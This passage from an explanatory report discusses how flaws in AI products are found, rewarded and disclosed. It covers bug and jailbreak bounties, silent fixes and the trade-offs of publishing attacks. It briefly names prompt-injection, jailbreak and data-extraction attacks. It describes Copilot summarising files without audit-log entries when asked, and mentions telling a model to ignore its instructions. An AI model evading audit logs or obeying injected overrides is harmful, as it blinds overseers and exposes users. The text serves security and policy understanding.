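Vendors have some advantages over academics because they can see their customers' logs and don't need an attack to be novel. Forcepoint and Unit 42 reported real web pages that would probably have been too crude for a conference paper. Vendors' commercial motive shows mainly in how they label attacks, such as rating an injection "critical" when no suitable agent was likely to read it.

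In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. The payment depends mostly on how much damage the flaw could do, so a simple attack can earn as much as an ingenious one. When Google started a separate bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025, it offered the highest rewards, starting at $20,000, for attacks that make an assistant take harmful actions in a user's account. It excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what a model writes.

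Companies have bought jailbreaks through separate programmes. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak against particular safeguards. OpenAI also required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. The payments give people a reason to look for flaws and report them privately, but other developers and customers may never learn what they found.

Developers sometimes fix flaws without telling anyone. Those who run online services have little need to announce a repair, because customers don't have to install anything. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security training company Pistachio, found that Microsoft's Copilot could summarise a file without recording this in the customer's audit log if the user asked it not to link to the file. Microsoft fixed the flaw the next month, but told Korman that it would not notify customers or issue a CVE number.

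The fix prevented new gaps in the logs but did nothing about old ones. A company investigating a leak from that spring could have cleared an employee based on an incomplete log. Silent fixes also make it harder to compare published attacks with real flaws, because nobody can count the flaws that developers don't disclose.

### When publication helps attackers

In ordinary computer security, many people believe publishing a flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined this belief in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019) and warned AI researchers not to assume it holds for their field.

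In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publication's effect on attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the method anyway and whether they can use it. A paper makes little difference to a spy agency that already knows the method, or to a petty thief who can't follow the mathematics. It helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to use the method but not enough to invent it.

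Publication's effect on defenders depends on whether a fix exists and how quickly it spreads. Software developers can often send out a repair within days. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with master-key locks, which let each tenant open one door and the caretaker open all of them. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a method, already known to some locksmiths, for working out the master key from one tenant's key, the matching lock and a few blank keys. The owner of a large building couldn't cheaply replace every lock.

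A simplified calculation shows how these factors combine. Suppose a share $a$ of capable attackers would know about a flaw even if nobody published it, and each attacker who knows about it does harm at a steady rate. Without publication, the flaw stays open for a time $H$. With publication, all the capable attackers know about it, but defenders fix it after a time $T$. Publication reduces the total harm if

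$$T < aH$$

If the flaw would otherwise stay open for two years and publication leads to a fix in two weeks, publishing is better as long as more than about 2% of the attackers would have known about the flaw anyway. If the fix takes a year, that share has to be over 50%. If no fix ever comes, publishing can't reduce the harm to people who are already exposed. If the researchers wait until the developer has fixed the flaw, $T$ is zero and their paper can't help anyone attack that product.

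The attack that recovered the last layer of OpenAI's models is close to this best case. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the paper appeared, and attackers had little use for the stolen layer, so the paper gave them almost nothing. The attack wouldn't have stayed secret for long anyway, and other companies learned from the paper which interface features to check.

Prompt injection has no complete fix, so by this calculation publishing it could only do harm, but the harm was probably small because $a$ must have been close to 1. At least one company says it found the problem before it became widely known, and anyone who experiments with a language model for long enough might try telling it to ignore its instructions.

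Publishing an attack can also help people who are not yet exposed to it. Few companies had connected a language model to their email in 2022, so the warning came in time for them to decide what an assistant should be allowed to do. Many later gave assistants broad access anyway, but they could have known the risk.

Revealing how to attack a particular target while it is still vulnerable is much riskier than describing a general technique. The person who attacked Cline seems to have copied a researcher's publicly visible tests. The attacker wouldn't have learned which project to choose or how to reach its publishing tokens from general knowledge of prompt injection.

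The comparison with locks fits Glaze, a tool that protects artists' images, more closely. In 2024 Robert Hönig, Javier Rando and colleagues showed that easy steps, such as enlarging an image with ordinary upscaling software, could undo much of the protection. Artists who had already posted their work could do nothing about copies already made, but others learned not to rely on the tool. Whether that justified publication depends on how many artists were in each group.

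These questions hardly arise for most of the 88 papers in the survey, because few criminals could profit from the errors of a laboratory image classifier. Such papers are fairly safe to publish for the same reasons that practitioners find them disappointing.

Publication may help more attackers as AI agents improve. Carlini and colleagues found when building their benchmark that published code often doesn't run, which used to be an obstacle for anyone without expertise. An agent that can repair the code and adapt the method lets more people use published attacks, although a company can use the same agent to test its own defences.

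### How researchers disclose flaws in AI systems

Most researchers who find a flaw in an AI product follow the usual practice in computer security. They report it privately to the developer, wait for a fix, and publish after an agreed date or a deadline, often 90 days. The team that got ChatGPT to repeat its training data told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November. Radware published ZombieAgent about three weeks after OpenAI had fixed it.

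A publication deadline gives the developer a reason to act. Cline, for example, removed its vulnerable agent only after the researcher had published. A researcher who had promised to wait for a fix might have waited much longer.

A ninety-day disclosure period suits a bug in a program better than a weakness in a model. Ninety days is long enough to change an interface, but nobody can make a language model immune to prompt injection in that time. The team that attacked ChatGPT pointed out that OpenAI could block the prompt they had used, but the model would still have memorised its training data, and another prompt might extract it.

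It can also be hard to know whom to tell. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on several others, so a researcher who warns only one developer leaves the rest exposed. In 2025, a group of more than 30 researchers, including Shayne Longpre, proposed a shared centre that would pass such reports to every affected developer. They also proposed a standard form on which the person reporting a flaw would give the exact version of the system and the steps needed to reproduce the flaw. These details would help with the "model ambiguity" that *Chasing Shadows* found. For an attack that works only some of the time, the person would also give the success rate and the number of attempts.

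A shared centre would create a risk of leaks, because it would hold working attacks, many without a fix, and each additional developer who receives a report could leak it. Still, attackers already share jailbreaks with one another, so developers who don't share reports are at a disadvantage.

From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This could improve the official record of real attacks, but the notifications aren't public, and the requirement doesn't cover flaws that only researchers have exploited.

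Testers also face legal risks. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid users to bypass safeguards, so a company can close a tester's account or even sue. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who studies a model's harmful answers instead of its security. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such research from the ban on bypassing technical protections.

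Longpre and others had called that year for a "safe harbour", in which companies promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules and not to suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts may matter more, since lawsuits are rare and losing access ends a project immediately. In January 2026 the bug bounty company HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt.

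Such a promise binds only the company that makes it. Unlike a criminal, a researcher who wants to test an assistant connected to one firm's email, another's calendar and a third's payment service may need permission from all three.
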